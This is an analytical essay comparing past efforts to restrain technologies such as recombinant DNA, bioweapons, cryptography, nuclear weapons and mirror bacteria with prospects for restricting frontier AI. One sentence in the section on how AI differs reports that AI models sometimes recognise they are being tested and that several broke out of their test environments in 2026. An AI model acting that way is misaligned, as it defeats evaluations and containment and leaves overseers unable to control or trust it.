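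Giving up mirror bacteria sacrifices little. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few likely benefits beyond scientific curiosity, and notes that chemists could make the useful molecules without the bacteria. The US National Science Foundation nevertheless awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to build mirror cells, and China and the European Commission also funded related research. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that researchers have scaled back or abandoned these projects, and that the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

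UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms, and the July 2026 US policy bars federal funding for creating them. But no binding global ban exists yet, and many of the restrictions don't cover private funding, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

Scientists disagree about how early to stop research that could lead to mirror cells. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins, could make new medicines much easier to produce, but it would also be a big step towards a mirror cell. Some researchers in the field consider hard limits premature because nobody can yet build even an ordinary living cell from its parts. They would make the rules stricter once someone does. That may not be far off, because in 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic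 cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, think it is unsafe to wait for warning signs, because few are reliable and the first mirror organism might be impossible to contain. They want the United States to work closely with China on prevention and to promise never to create mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. Unilateral restraint is easier to defend here than with AI, since a country that created mirror life first would gain very little. But this restraint has hardly been tested so far, since scientists originally estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. Dario Amodei has warned that a sufficiently powerful AI could shorten that time considerably, The Straits Times reports.

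### How the cases compare

| Case | Military or commercial value | Capable actors | Visibility | Substitutes | Graded alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, but mostly in the future | Dozens of laboratories | Low, though scientists published their work | Safer experiments | Levels of containment | Wide compliance, then looser rules |
| Biological weapons | Limited for nuclear powers | Several states | Very low | Nuclear weapons | Defensive research | A treaty with a huge secret violation |
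| Cryptography | High | Any skilled programmer | Very low | None for online trade | Short or shared keys | Government gave up |
| Pathogen research | Mainly medical | Well-equipped laboratories | Moderate, through grant applications | Partial | Case-by-case review | Repeated changes of policy |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high for the military | A few states | High for missiles and large plants | Other missiles, civilian reactors | Inspected partial limits | Full control failed, but partial limits worked for decades |
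| Mirror bacteria | Little | None yet | Low | Chemical production | Limits on key components | No known attempts and no binding ban |

States sometimes accepted limits on technology they valued highly. Both superpowers agreed to limit their missiles because each could count the other's and kept other weapons. The Soviet Union expected some military value from its secret biological weapons programme, which was very hard to detect, and there were no inspectors to find it. Encryption was the least promising technology to restrict, because people everywhere wanted it and anyone could copy it.

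Substitutes and graded rules seem to have helped most. They let biologists continue nearly all their research and let countries without nuclear weapons build reactors. But six cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, and someone else could reasonably fill in parts of the table differently.

### Where AI differs

Frontier AI is valuable to both armies and companies. A biologist who obeyed the 1974 pause risked losing a race to publish, while an AI company that stopped for seven months could lose its lead and many customers. The 2023 open letter on AI asked for a pause of about that length, but the companies continued their work.

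AI resembles nuclear weapons in that few organisations can train a frontier model, but the capability spreads faster. Almost 20 years after Hiroshima, only five countries had tested a bomb, while open-weight models now match the best closed ones within months. Once someone publishes a model's weights, AI is much more like cryptography. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares the two because both are immaterial, run on general-purpose hardware, have many legitimate uses and can protect as well as harm. The comparison is weaker for new frontier models, which take a giant data centre to train, unlike the encryption programs people wrote in the 1990s.

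A data centre is about as easy to find as a missile factory, but its output is much harder to inspect. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong.

Some restricted uses of AI have substitutes. A drug company, for example, may be able to use a specialised model or get vetted access to a stronger one. But a company that wants the most capable general model has no substitute for it, and a government that fears its rival's model may not accept a weaker one.

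AI can be restricted by degrees without being banned, for example through staged access and capability thresholds. Asilomar's second principle, that containment should match the estimated risk, is hard to apply when developers can't estimate the risk. Biologists could use weakened bacteria in a sealed room to test whether their fears were justified, but AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and several broke out of their test environments in 2026. The pathogen policies also worked through grants, which would give a government little influence over AI companies that have their own money.

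### How advocates and critics read the same history

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement to halt work on superintelligence, cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily prohibit research when they are unsure they can contain a new threat. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* also credits Asilomar, but argues that commercial rivals, unlike scientific ones, "rarely hold back". Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under competitive pressure from Airbus.

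The distinction is useful but slightly overstated. Commercial interest had already begun during the 1974 pause, when Stanford applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA technique, although nobody yet had a product to sell. Asilomar is also weak support for a ban that might last decades, because its participants lifted most of a seven-month pause and let research continue under conditions. That is closer to what supporters of pacing want.

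Opinions also differ on the American effort to control cryptography in the 1990s. Homeland Security Newswire mentions it alongside Asilomar, as an example of a government trying to manage a new risk. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* presents the export controls as a lesson in poor regulation, a reading that fits the outcome better.

Critics of nuclear arms control can cite the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, and advocates can cite the INF Treaty of 1987. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on more than 50 years of inspections under over a dozen agreements, and considers rules for very large groups of AI chips relatively practical to check. Outside nuclear weapons, it finds only two major arms-control agreements since the Second World War that required verification, so most of the experience comes from one kind of technology. *AI Researchers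 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports critics' arguments that agreements cannot change conflicting interests, and that successful ones may even make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. The 1987 treaty doesn't settle whether agreements can change interests, because Soviet policy was already changing under Mikhail Gorbachev, and better relations may have been as much a cause of the treaty as a result of it.

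Earlier limits on weapons have a mixed record, so it is easy to choose cases that suit a conclusion. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists early rules on submarines, poison gas and weapons dropped from the air, which broke down in wartime. It also lists successes, such as limits on blinding lasers and on weapons in Antarctica, and cases in which countries held back without any formal agreement, as with neutron bombs. Many of the successes involve weapons that armies could easily do without, so simply counting them would make restraint on AI look too easy. Counting famous failures would make it look too hard, because secret weapons programmes get wide publicity when someone exposes them, while weapons that nobody built leave historians much less evidence.
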